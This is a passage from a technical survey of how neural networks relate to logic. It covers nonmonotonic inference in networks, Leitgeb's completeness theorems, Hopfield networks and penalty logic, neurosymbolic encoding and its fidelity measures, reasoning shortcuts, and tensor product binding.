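The failure occurs because the run starts from only the features the two descriptions share, and these don't include the ones that made f fire. Negative weights aren't the cause, since this network has no inhibition. Balkenius and Gärdenfors found this failure in 1991 with overlapping patterns. In their example, neurons 1 and 3 each excite neuron 4 strongly, while neuron 2 inhibits it weakly. The patterns {1, 2} and {2, 3} each switch on neuron 4, but their disjunction is {2}, which only inhibits it.

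### Networks that settle in more than one way

Balkenius and Gärdenfors defined inference for networks with graded activations and connections in both directions. A premise sets a minimum activation for each neuron. The network updates until its activity settles, and after each update any neuron below its minimum is raised back to it. The premise implies every pattern whose levels the settled state meets or exceeds. With on/off neurons, this is the procedure used above.

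Reflexivity follows at once from this definition, as does the rule that two conclusions can be joined with "and". Cumulativity was harder. Balkenius and Gärdenfors thought that almost all networks satisfied it, but they also found one that didn't. It has four neurons, with connections of equal weight in both directions:

- neurons 1 and 4 excite each other with weight 2
- neurons 1 and 2 excite each other with weight 1
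- neurons 3 and 4 excite each other with weight 3
- neurons 2 and 3 inhibit each other with weight −10

If neuron 1 is the input, neurons 2 and 4 turn on. Neuron 2 is already blocking neuron 3 by the time excitation from neuron 4 reaches it, so the network settles with 1, 2 and 4 on. If neuron 4 is the input, neuron 3 turns on before neuron 2 can, and the network settles with 1, 3 and 4 on. Neurons 1 and 4 therefore imply each other but have different further conclusions, which cumulativity forbids.

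The failure disappeared when Balkenius and Gärdenfors simulated the network with a different rule for combining inputs, called shunting. Under this rule, excitation has less effect the closer a neuron is to its maximum, and inhibition has less effect the closer it is to its minimum. Both inputs then led to the same state, with neuron 2 at 0.12 and neuron 3 at 0.71. All the shunting networks they simulated behaved cumulatively, but Balkenius and Gärdenfors had no proof that every shunting network does.

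Leitgeb avoids the problem by defining a result of propagation only when the network reaches the same stable state from every starting state while the input stays on. The four-neuron network fails this test because, with neuron 1 held on, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} are both stable. Cumulativity then has a simple proof, even with cycles. If S₂ adds to S₁ only neurons that would have come on anyway, the state the network settles into under S₁ is also stable under S₂. Since there is only one stable state under S₂, the two results are the same.

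### A network for every consistent set of conditionals

Leitgeb works with "inhibition nets", which have on/off neurons and no weights. Excitatory connections run from one neuron to another, and inhibitory connections run from a neuron to an excitatory connection, which they block. A neuron fires if the input includes it or if an active neuron reaches it through an unblocked connection. Each net also has a bias neuron that is always on. A net is hierarchical if it has no cycles. Leitgeb showed that an inhibition net can reproduce the behaviour of any on/off network with fixed weights.

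In 2001 he proved that CL is sound and complete for finite hierarchical inhibition nets. Soundness means that the conditionals true of any such net obey the rules of CL, provided that the denotations meet a few conditions. For instance, "and" must denote a union, and a formula's set must contain the set of every formula that follows from it. Completeness means that for any consistent set of conditionals closed under the rules of CL, there is a finite hierarchical net of which exactly those conditionals are true.

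The completeness proof builds the net. It starts from a result of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, who had shown that every such set of conditionals corresponds to a collection of situations, some more normal than others. The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is true in the collection if ψ holds in all the most normal situations where φ holds. Leitgeb turns the collection into a net as follows:

1. Each situation gets one neuron, in addition to the bias.
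2. A formula denotes the neurons of all the situations in which it is not true, together with the bias.
3. If there are situations more normal than a given one, its neuron fires unless all of their neurons are on. If there are none, it fires only when the input switches it on.

A small example shows why this works. Situation 1 is an ordinary flying bird, situation 2 is a flightless penguin and situation 3 is a stone. The flying bird is more normal than the penguin, and the stone is not ranked against either. Without the bias, bird = {3}, penguin = {1, 3} and flies = {2, 3}. Neuron 2 fires unless neuron 1 is on.

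| Premise | Input | Settled state | Neurons still off |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | {3} | {2, 3} | 1 |
| penguin | {1, 3} | {1, 3} | 2 |
| not bird | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 3 |

The neurons that stay off mark the most normal situations compatible with the premise. For "bird", the most normal situation is the flying bird, and the settled state contains flies = {2, 3}. For "penguin", it is the flightless penguin, and the settled state contains ¬flies = {1}. The network also handles "not" correctly, since the premise "not bird" doesn't lead to "flies". With only three situations, the network infers that whatever flies is a bird, but adding a bat as a fourth situation would remove that inference.

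An active neuron in this network means that a possibility has been ruled out. Neuron 1, for instance, is active for everything that isn't an ordinary flying bird. The theorem therefore guarantees a network with the required inferences, but not one whose neurons detect features such as feathers or wings. The network can also be large, because it needs at least one neuron for each combination of atoms if the conditionals rule none out completely. For 20 atoms, that is more than a million neurons.

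### Five systems and five classes of nets

In his 2003 paper, Leitgeb matched each of five systems from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor with a class of finite inhibition nets. Each system is sound and complete for its class.

| System | What it adds to C | Class of nets |
|---|---|---|
| C | nothing | Nets that settle uniquely on every input denoted by a formula; cycles allowed |
| CL | Loop | Nets without cycles |
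| P | Loop and Or | Nets without cycles whose meaningful neurons are "antitone" |
| CM | Monotonicity | Nets for C without inhibitory connections |
| M | Contraposition | Nets for P without inhibitory connections |

For P, Leitgeb divides the neurons into meaningful ones, which formulas can denote, and auxiliary ones, which they cannot. "Or" denotes an intersection and "not" a complement within the meaningful neurons. A network is antitone if adding meaningful neurons to the input can switch other meaningful neurons off but never on. In such a network, a meaningful neuron outside the input can come on only if it would also come on without any input. This restores the Or rule, because a neuron that comes on for both φ and ψ also comes on for the intersection of the sets they denote. The network with the albatross and the crow is not antitone, because a switches on f, which is otherwise off.

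Leitgeb's penguin network isn't antitone either, again because the bird neuron switches on the flight neuron. He remarks in passing that the network belongs to the class for P if all its neurons count as meaningful, but this conflicts with his definition. The network also violates Or. It infers "if it is a bird, it flies" from "bird" and, trivially, from that same formula. The disjunction of these two premises is a tautology, so Or would require the network to infer the formula from no information. But without input, the flight neuron stays off. The slip doesn't affect the theorems, but it shows how much the class for P differs from the usual picture of feature detectors that excite one another. The network built from situations does belong to the class for P.

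Antitonicity concerns the outcome of every possible run, so Leitgeb also gives a condition one can check from the wiring. Roughly, every path from one meaningful neuron to another must pass through an odd number of inhibitions. Nets that meet this condition obey P, but some antitone nets don't meet it. Leitgeb admits that his clauses for "or" and "not" are less well motivated than the one for "and", and that he adopted them mainly to obtain the theorem for P.

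CM and M describe networks in which no conclusion is lost. M's extra rule, contraposition, turns "birds typically fly" into "what doesn't fly is typically not a bird". In the nets for M, which have no inhibition, a larger input can't switch a neuron off, and antitonicity prevents it from switching a meaningful neuron on. The input therefore has no effect on any meaningful neuron outside it, so the only inferences are those that hold by default or follow from the denotations alone.

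Leitgeb's *Interpreted Dynamical Systems and Qualitative Laws* (2005) extends the approach from neural networks to dynamical systems in general. Such a system has a set of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Formulas denote states, and an ordering determines when one state contains all the information in another. The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is true if the system, with φ's state as its fixed input, settles in a state that contains all the information in ψ's state. C is the logic of these ordered systems, and CL is the logic of hierarchical ones. The examples include neural networks, logic programs and evolutionary systems, so these rules of inference are not specific to neurons.

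### Hopfield networks and the cheapest set of broken rules

Blutner, in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (2004), extended the idea of Balkenius and Gärdenfors to Hopfield networks, in which the connections between two neurons have the same weight in both directions and no neuron connects to itself. Activity ranges from −1 to 1, and Blutner reads 0 as no information. If a neuron stands for the atom p, an activity of −1 represents "not p". For single atoms, this avoids the problem of requiring a neuron to be off.

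The network's energy in a state s is E(s) = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, with one term for each pair of neurons. Energy is low when neurons joined by a positive weight agree and neurons joined by a negative weight disagree. Blutner holds the premise fixed, finds the lowest-energy states that extend it, and accepts whatever holds in all of them. He proves that this inference relation is reflexive and satisfies both cautious rules. The cautious rules hold because adding a conclusion to the premise removes none of the lowest-energy states, which all contain it already.

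His example has three neurons, with weights of 0.2 between neurons 1 and 2, 0.1 between 1 and 3, and −1 between 2 and 3. If neuron 1 is held at 1, there are four possible combinations of values for the other two.

| Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.3 |

The second row has the lowest energy, so p₁ implies p₂ and not p₃. Blutner translates each connection into a default rule whose weight is the size of the connection. Here the rules are p₁ ↔ p₂ with weight 0.2, p₁ ↔ p₃ with weight 0.1, and p₂ ↔ ¬p₃ with weight 1. They cannot all hold if p₁ is true, so the second is given up because it has the lowest weight. Blutner proves that the network and the rules yield the same inferences as long as each atom has its own neuron and both premise and conclusion are conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms. The rules are closely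 related to penalty logic, which counts only the rules that fail.

The theorem assumes that the network reaches the state with the lowest energy, but an ordinary Hopfield network may not. Suppose neuron 3 updates first in the example. It receives 0.1 from neuron 1 and goes to 1. Neuron 2 then receives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and goes to −1. The network is stuck in the third row, where changing either neuron alone would raise the energy. In this state, p₂ and p₃ have the opposite of their values in the lowest-energy state. Blutner therefore relies on Boltzmann machines, which add random noise and gradually reduce it so that the network can escape such states.

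Blutner applies the scheme to English vowels. The defaults, from strongest to weakest, are that vowels are back, that back vowels are low, that back vowels are not high, and that vowels that aren't low are rounded. Given only "vowel", the most favoured outcome is /a/, which is low. Given "high vowel", it is /u/, which isn't low. The second result also needs the strict rule that no vowel is both low and high. A Hopfield network with one neuron per feature can't implement that rule, so Blutner imposes it from outside.

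### Do the theorems show equal computational power?

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that dynamical systems, including neural networks, can compute more than symbol-manipulating systems and are therefore the right tool for modelling cognition. Günther (2014), in *Logical Symbolicism vs. Dynamicist Connectionism*, uses Leitgeb's theorems to dispute this. Every interpreted dynamical system obeys the rules of C, and every consistent theory closed under those rules has a dynamical system that matches it. Since one can translate in both directions, Günther concludes that the two kinds of system do not differ substantially in computational or representational power.

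The conclusion is true for finite on/off networks, but it follows without the theorems. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a finite table can list everything Prop does, and any computer can look up a table. Leitgeb's contribution is to show that the table always has the structure of a recognisable logic.

Van Gelder's claim of greater power concerned recurrent networks, and the results behind it rely on activations of unlimited precision. Günther replies that physical systems are noisy and that the precision these networks need grows with the length of the computation, so nobody has a plausible account of how to build one. This argument is a stronger reply to van Gelder than the translation between networks and logics.

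The conditionals record where such a system settles when its input is the denotation of a formula, but not how long it takes or which states it passes through. They therefore fall short of the complete symbolic description that Günther also says every such system has. A system that never settles has no conditional theory in this sense. Leitgeb says more carefully that the laws describe these systems "in a sense, even completely".

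Günther also considers it an open question whether the states of actual neural networks have the ordering that Leitgeb assumes. He adds that knowledge bases and neural networks may differ in efficiency. Adding a conditional to a knowledge base takes one line, whereas the corresponding network may need new wiring throughout. Once correctly wired, however, the network may reach its conclusions much faster.

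### The same inferences from different mechanisms

Two networks can make the same inferences through different connections. For example, networks A and B each have neurons b, w and f for "bird", "wings" and "flies", all with threshold 1. In network A, b excites w and w excites f, both with weight 1. Network B has the same connections plus one of weight 1 from b to f.

Prop is the same in both networks. Any input that contains b switches on all three neurons, {w} leads to {w, f}, and the remaining inputs lead only to themselves. Every conditional therefore has the same truth value in both networks, whatever sets of neurons the formulas denote. But if an experimenter switches on b and holds w off, f stays off in A, where b leads to flight only through wings, and comes on in B, which has a second route from b to f.

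No conditional can reveal this difference, because a premise can only switch neurons on. The premise "bird and not wings" doesn't help, because it switches on f directly in both networks, since the complement of {w} is {b, f}.

A conditional does support a weaker causal claim. If f comes on in a run that starts from b alone, activity in b is enough to produce activity in f under those conditions. One also has to check that f stays off without b, because in an antitone network f might be on by default, and "birds fly" would then be true even though b has no effect on f. The inferences can thus show that one set of neurons affects another, but finding the route between them also requires switching neurons off.

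### What changes in a modern network

Leitgeb's theorem for CL assumes on/off neurons, no cycles, and atoms whose denotations are fixed in advance. Networks used today violate all three assumptions, and each violation has different consequences.

Kisby and colleagues call the restriction to on/off neurons unrealistic in practice. With graded activations, the set of active neurons no longer determines which neurons become active next. Suppose b counts as active from 0.5 upwards and excites f with weight 1, and f needs an input of 1 to become active. Then b activates f at an activity of 1 but not at 0.6, although the set of active neurons is initially {b} in both cases. Prop is therefore no longer a function of sets, and the four laws have to be reformulated before they can be tested. Later work does this with graded truth values.

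A standard image classifier has no cycles. Neither does a single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But when a language model writes a text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. This process is not guaranteed to settle, and without a settled state there is no Prop. If a network with cycles does settle uniquely, C still holds but Loop may fail.

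The assumption about atoms is the hardest to replace. The rules of CL hold no matter which neurons the atoms denote, so finding that a trained network's conditionals obey those rules is not evidence that the labels are right.

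## Building a network that satisfies given formulas

The previous section covered how to find which conditionals are true of a given network. Engineers often have the opposite problem, where they know some rules about a task and want a network that satisfies them, either from the start or by the end of training. Leitgeb's completeness proof builds a network from a set of conditionals, but it needs at least one neuron for every situation. The constructions in this section mostly need one neuron per atom and a few extra neurons.

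Judging whether such a construction has worked requires a definition of what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives a definition intended to cover most methods in use.

### When a network encodes a knowledge base

The definition divides the neurons into visible neurons, which carry logical information, and hidden neurons, which only help with the computation. Two states that agree on the visible neurons therefore count as the same. The computation time is the number of neuron updates that make up one logical step.

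The limit states of a network with finitely many states are those it visits infinitely often from some starting point. They include any state in which the network settles and every state in a cycle that it repeats forever. With graded activations, a state is also a limit state if the network comes back ever closer to it without reaching it.

An encoding function then maps each state to a set of interpretations. In the simplest case, each visible neuron stands for one atom, which is true when the neuron is on. Odense and d'Avila Garcez restrict the choice of encoding function, since an arbitrary function would let any network encode anything. Finally, an aggregation function combines the sets for the limit states into one, by union or intersection.

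Call the resulting set M(N), for a network N, and let M(L) be the set of models of a knowledge base L. The two central definitions are:

- N is a neural model of L if M(N) is not empty and M(N) ⊆ M(L).
- N is a semantic encoding of L if it is a neural model of L and, for every knowledge base L′, L entails L′ exactly when M(N) ⊆ M(L′).

A neural model never ends up violating L, but it may also satisfy formulas that L does not entail. A semantic encoding satisfies exactly the formulas that L entails. With finitely many atoms, this is equivalent to M(N) = M(L), because some formula is true in exactly the interpretations in M(N), and L must entail it.

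In the two-neuron network from the first section, the neurons stand for the atoms A and B. Each has a constant input, or bias, of 2 and inhibits both itself and the other. From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so these are its limit states. The first corresponds to the interpretation in which both atoms are false, and the second to the one in which both are true. These interpretations are exactly the two models of "A if and only if B" (A ↔ B), so the network is a semantic encoding of that formula. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare the alternation to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that viewers see alternately from two sides.

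If we remove all the connections and keep the biases, both neurons are always on and (1, 1) is the only limit state. The network is still a neural model of A ↔ B but no longer a semantic encoding of it, because it also makes A true, which A ↔ B does not entail.

Aggregating by intersection would be a mistake here because no interpretation makes A both true and false, so M(N) would be empty. Intersection suits networks in which each state determines the truth of only some atoms. Suppose a classifier processes one image at a time and outputs "bird" for image 1 and "no bird" for image 2. Each state leaves open what the other image shows. Only one interpretation is compatible with both states, and the intersection contains only that one. The union would contain three of the four interpretations, so we could conclude only that if image 2 shows a bird, so does image 1. Logic Tensor Networks, which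 train networks on formulas with predicates, also use intersection.

By the same reasoning, a set of labelled images is a knowledge base made up of atoms such as "image 17 shows a cat". d'Avila Garcez and Odense conclude that ordinary training on labelled data is a way of encoding a knowledge base in a network.

The framework covers methods that map network states to interpretations, but not those that map states directly to sentences.

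### Networks that compute a logic program

A logic program is a set of rules such as C ← A, read "C if A". The atom on the left is the rule's head, and the condition on the right is its body. A rule with an empty body, such as A ←, states a fact. Every program has a consequence operator, T, which takes a set of atoms assumed to be true and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies are true under that assumption. The models of the program are the sets that T leaves unchanged.

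Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the program {C ← A, C ← B, A ←}. Applied to {B, C}, the operator T returns {A, C}, because A is a fact and C follows from B. B is not in the output because no rule has it as a head. Applied to {A, C}, T returns {A, C}, so {A, C} is a model. It is the only model, since every output of T contains A and not B.

The network has visible neurons A, B and C and one hidden neuron, h. Connections of weight 1 run from A to h, from B to h and from h to C. Neuron A has a bias of 1 and the others have a bias of −1, and a neuron fires if its total input is at least 0. So A always comes on, B always goes off, h comes on if A or B was on, and C comes on if h was. Starting from {B, C} with h off, the network runs as follows.

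| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | on | off | on |
| 1 | on | off | on | off |
| 2 | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |

After one update the visible state is {A}, which is not what T returns, because the signal from B has only reached h. After two updates it is {A, C}, which matches T. The result is correct from any starting state, since C is on after two updates exactly when A or B was on at the start. The network therefore computes T with a computation time of 2.

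Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that such a network is a semantic encoding of its program if each model has a state that represents it, one logical step of the network always matches one application of T, and both the network and T always settle. T leaves a model unchanged, so a network that starts in a state representing a model keeps representing it until it settles. Conversely, once the network has settled, another application of T changes nothing, so the network's state represents a model.

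The classical formulas A → C, B → C and A have two models, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, because they don't rule B out. In a logic program, by contrast, an atom that no rule supports is false. The same network makes ¬B true, so it is a neural model of the classical knowledge base but not a semantic encoding of it.

Researchers call constructions of this kind CORE methods. One of the best known, CILP (Connectionist Inductive Logic Programming), has an input neuron for each atom in a rule's body, a hidden neuron for each rule and an output neuron for each head. It feeds the output back to the input so that T can be applied repeatedly. CILP's activations range from −1 to 1. An atom is true if its neuron's activation is above some threshold, false if it is below the negative of that threshold, and unknown in between. Graded activations make the network trainable by backpropagation, the standard method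 for adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. An older system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), handles programs without negation or cycles. It had no soundness proof until Odense and d'Avila Garcez proved soundness for a simplified version with on/off neurons.

The guarantee does not hold when T does not settle. For the program A ← ¬A, each application of T reverses the truth value of A, so both T and the network alternate forever. T always settles when no atom in the program depends on itself, directly or through other atoms.

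*Neural logic programs and neural nets* does the reverse, turning any on/off network into a program, assuming that a neuron stays on once activated. Each neuron becomes the head of one rule, its inputs become the body, and the rule keeps the neuron's weights and threshold. In the bird network, f becomes the head of a rule with body b, p, weights 1 and −2, and threshold 1. Since f fires only when b is on and p is off, this is the ordinary rule f ← b ∧ ¬p. The program is equivalent to the network in every case because it copies each neuron. This copying may not make the network easier to understand, since a neuron with a thousand inputs becomes a rule with a thousand weighted conditions.

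### How training can remove a rule

d'Avila Garcez and Odense use the term strong encoding for methods that set the weights directly. Such a method comes with a proof that the network encodes the knowledge base, but the proof applies to the weights as the designer set them. They warn that the knowledge may simply disappear as training on data continues. One would hope that training preserves useful rules, but no theorem ensures it.

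In the example network, a small change to one weight can break a rule. Suppose training lowers the weight from B to h from 1 to 0.9. With only B on, h now receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and stays off, so C ← B no longer works. With an initial weight of 2, the rule would keep working until the weight fell below 1.

The damaged network still meets the definition of a semantic encoding. It settles with A and C on, because A is a fact and the connection from A is intact, and this limit state represents the program's only model. The lost rule makes no difference here because {C ← A, A ←} has the same model as the full program, but someone who hard-wired C ← B would want to know that it is gone. The damage shows only when the facts change. If we swap the biases of A and B, so that B is now the fact, the intact network settles with B and C on and the damaged one with only B on. Testing an encoded rule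 after training therefore requires inputs that make its body true.

Some constraints survive training because they don't depend on the weights. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call these hard encodings. Many classifiers have one output neuron per category and select the most active one, usually after a "softmax" layer that turns the outputs into probabilities. Barring ties, this architecture satisfies "exactly one category applies" throughout training. With ten categories, it allows 10 of the 1,024 combinations of true and false. But only a few constraints can be built in this way, and some architectures satisfy theirs only approximately. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, are designed to give the same output when an object moves within the picture, but in practice the output of most of them changes somewhat.

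### Penalty logic and energy

Penalty logic, which Pinkas developed to match the behaviour of Hopfield networks, treats formulas as evidence of varying strength, whereas rules in a logic program hold without qualification. Each formula has a confidence value, which is the penalty for violating it. The penalty of an interpretation is the sum of the values of the formulas it makes false, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest total. A contradictory knowledge base can therefore have models. If A has confidence 3 and ¬A has confidence 1, making A true gives a penalty of 1 and making it false gives a penalty of 3, so A is true in the model.

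For a slightly larger case, let A ↔ B have confidence 3 and A have confidence 1.

| A | B | Violated formulas | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A ↔ B | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | A ↔ B and A | 4 |

The only model makes both atoms true. To turn the formulas into a network, we write the penalty as arithmetic on the neurons' values, a and b, which are 0 or 1. The expression a + b − 2ab equals 1 when the values differ and 0 when they agree, so it marks a violation of A ↔ B. Similarly, 1 − a marks a violation of A. The total penalty is:

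3(a + b − 2ab) + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a + 3b − 6ab

The energy of a Hopfield network with these two neurons is −wab − (bias of A)a − (bias of B)b, where w is the weight between them. This equals the penalty, apart from the constant 1, if w = 6 and the biases are −2 and −3. The four states then have the same order by energy as by penalty. A formula about three atoms can produce a term such as abc, which connections between pairs of neurons cannot express, so the network may need hidden neurons.

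Pinkas proved that this translation works for every knowledge base in penalty logic, and that every Hopfield network corresponds to such a knowledge base. The result concerns how states rank by energy and doesn't ensure that the network will reach the lowest-energy state, as Blutner's three-neuron network showed.

In the example, A receives −2 + 6b and B receives −3 + 6a. At (1, 1) both inputs are positive, so the network stays there. At (0, 0) both are negative, so it stays there too, although the penalty is 1 and a better state exists. From (1, 0), the network reaches the model (1, 1) if B updates first and settles in (0, 0) if A does. The neurons must update one at a time, because with simultaneous updates the network would alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever.

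The limit states are therefore (0, 0) and (1, 1), as in the first example, but here the network settles in one of them. By the definition, the network is a semantic encoding of A ↔ B alone. Both states satisfy this stronger formula, but from some starting states the network settles in (0, 0), where A is false despite the evidence for it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore assume that a Hopfield network always reaches a state of lowest energy when they prove that it encodes its knowledge base. Their later overview lists Hopfield networks and penalty logic as equivalent without this condition.

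Boltzmann machines add noise, which lets the network escape from (0, 0). In the long run, a state with penalty c has probability proportional to e^(−c/τ), where the temperature τ measures the noise. The example network is in its model (1, 1) about 70% of the time at τ = 1 and about 88% at τ = 0.5. Doubling both confidence values would have the same effect as halving the temperature. But at any fixed temperature, no state has probability zero, so all four are limit states and the network is not even a neural model of A ↔ B. Lowering the temperature slowly enough guarantees that the network reaches a state of lowest energy, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez call such slow cooling intractable in practice.

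### Measuring how nearly a network satisfies the formulas

A network that is in the right state 88% of the time is closer to encoding its knowledge base than one that is in it 70% of the time. Odense and d'Avila Garcez quantify this closeness with fidelity measures, which range from 0 to 1 and equal 1 exactly when the network is a neural model. The percentages for the Boltzmann machine are one such measure, the probability that the network's state represents a model.

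The paper's example is a network with one input and two outputs, Y₁ and Y₂, exactly one of which should be on. The input is on half the time. When it is on, the outputs come on independently with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. When it is off, the probabilities are 1 and 0.2. Both outputs are on with probability 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.16, and both are off with probability 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.21. The network violates the constraint with probability 0.37, so its fidelity is 0.63. The paper mistakenly gives the fidelity as 0.37.

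A second measure uses degrees of truth and scores the network by its worst limit state. Suppose the network alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and "A or B" should be true to a degree of at least 0.75 and "not A or not B" to a degree of at least 0.5. In (1, 1), the second formula has degree 0, which is 0.5 below its target, so the state scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In (0, 0), the first formula has degree 0, which is 0.75 below its target, so the state scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The network's fidelity is the lower score, 0.25.

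### Putting formulas into the training loss

Designers can train a network towards high fidelity instead of setting its weights by hand. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call such training soft encoding. Training reduces a number called the loss, which normally measures errors on labelled examples. Soft encoding adds a second term, which is large when the outputs violate the formulas.

One version, the semantic loss, treats each output as the probability that an atom is true. It adds up the probabilities of the formula's models and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Suppose a network should satisfy A ↔ B and outputs 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that both are false is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The formula therefore holds with probability 0.26, and the loss is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35.

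Raising B's output by 0.01 would increase the probability of the formula by 0.008, while raising A's by 0.01 would reduce it by 0.006. Training therefore raises B's output and lowers A's. The loss is zero when both outputs are 1 and also when both are 0, so the choice between these two solutions has to come from the data. If A is labelled true for this input, the loss on that label keeps A's output high, and the loss on the formula then raises B's.

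Because the formulas remain part of the loss, later training steps don't gradually undo them, as they can a hard-wired rule. If the formulas conflict with the data, training can find a compromise. However, training doesn't prove that the finished network satisfies the formulas. A semantic loss of zero on the training inputs means that the outputs satisfy the formulas on those inputs, but not necessarily on others. In practice the loss seldom reaches zero, and if engineers drop the semantic loss term in a later round of training, the network may stop satisfying the formulas.

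Added formulas do not necessarily help the network learn. d'Avila Garcez and Odense consider the probability that training reaches each interpretation that fits the training data. Ideally, adding formulas eliminates the interpretations that violate them and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If the correct interpretation had a probability of 0.2 and the eliminated interpretations had a total probability of 0.5, its probability rises to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. They caution that a real learning algorithm may not behave this way, because the term added for the formulas can change the loss unpredictably and even make the correct interpretation harder to reach.

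### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy every formula and fit all the data while its symbols mean something other than the designer intended. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A common test task for soft encodings illustrates how this can happen. *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, by Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, uses it as a running example. The network receives two images of handwritten digits and has to learn to recognise the digits, but the training data give only their sum. A formula requires the sum to equal the digit in the first image plus the digit in the second.

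If the sum is 3, the formula allows four readings: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. A single example doesn't show which is correct, but other pairs that contain the same digits usually do. How well this works depends on which pairs the data contain.

Suppose every training pair happens to combine an even digit with an odd one, and a network reads each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9.

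| Digits shown | True sum | Network's reading | Network's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| 4 and 7 | 11 | 5 and 6 | 11 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 and 5 | 8 |
| 3 and 7 | 10 | 2 and 6 | 8 |

On mixed pairs, as in the first two rows, the errors cancel. The network gets every training sum right, with zero loss, but every digit wrong. It would also get every sum right on a test set with the same kind of pairs. If the test pairs came evenly from all 100 combinations of two digits, it would get only half of the sums right.

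If the network gives the same reading to all images of a digit, only the correct reading and the swapped one fit such data. Adding pairs of zeros to the data excludes the swap. Their sum is 0, so the network must read each zero as 0. The pairs that combine a zero with an odd digit then determine the readings of the odd digits, and those determine the readings of the remaining even digits.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez cite work showing that, under some circumstances, certain encoding methods inevitably reach high accuracy by using concepts in the wrong way. They point out that these findings apply only to the techniques the experimenters tried. Nobody has yet derived the conditions for such shortcuts from first principles, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez hope that a general definition of encoding will make this possible.

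Their idealised account of added knowledge explains why formulas alone don't solve the problem. The swapped reading satisfies the addition formula, so it remains when the formula eliminates other interpretations. If the correct reading becomes twice as likely, so does the swapped one. Excluding it requires a formula or an example on which the two readings differ. Here a single labelled digit would be enough, since the swapped network reads a 7 as a 6.

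## Handling names, predicates and quantifiers

An atom such as "bird" has no parts, so propositional logic cannot express what "Ann sees Bob" and "Bob sees Ann" have in common or how they differ. Suppose neurons a, s and b stand for Ann, seeing and Bob. Both sentences switch on {a, s, b}, which does not show who sees whom because a union of sets has no order. This collision differs from that of the red apple and the green pear, whose patterns overlapped, because the patterns for Ann, seeing and Bob share no neurons.

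First-order logic divides atomic sentences into parts. A name denotes an individual, a predicate such as "sees" denotes a set of ordered pairs of individuals, and the quantifiers "every" (∀) and "some" (∃) generalise over individuals. If each atomic sentence had its own neuron instead, 1,000 names and 100 transitive verbs would require 100 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100 million neurons, and a rule such as "whoever sees Bob waves" would need a separate formula for every person.

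Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for keeping track of which item fills which position. The problem also arises with graded activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that if a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as do "4 − 7" and "7 − 4".

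### The demand for systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this to argue against connectionism, the view that neural networks are good models of the mind. They observed that anyone who can understand one sentence can also understand others. In an example from Gärdenfors, anyone who can represent "Abel hits Cain" and "Beatrice kisses David" can also represent "Cain hits David". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that connectionist models lack it.

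*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of thought. If it explains systematicity by building a symbol system out of neurons, it is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Connectionists responded with several networks, including Smolensky's, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says it was generally unclear whether these met the challenge.

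Gärdenfors rejects the choice between symbols and activations because he takes them to be two descriptions of one process. On this view, a network can have symbolic structure, but one still has to identify which feature of the activations distinguishes Cain as the hitter from Cain as the victim.

Robert Hadley later made the demand testable by grading systematicity as weak, quasi- or strong. A strongly systematic network can interpret new sentences in which words appear in positions they never had in training, such as "Bob" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) uses these grades to classify existing benchmarks, and separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations, either of which a network could have without the other.

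### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky's solution, published in 1987 and expanded in 1990, represents a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "Ann sees Bob", Ann fills the role of seer and Bob the role of seen. Fillers and roles are both vectors. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is the table of products formed by multiplying each entry of f by each entry of r. The sum of these tables over all pairs represents the whole structure.

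In a two-dimensional example, let Ann = (2, 1), Bob = (1, 3), seer = (1, 1) and seen = (1, −1), leaving out the verb for now.

| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ seer | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bob ⊗ seen | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| **Ann sees Bob** (sum) | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Bob ⊗ seer | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Ann ⊗ seen | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **Bob sees Ann** (sum) | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

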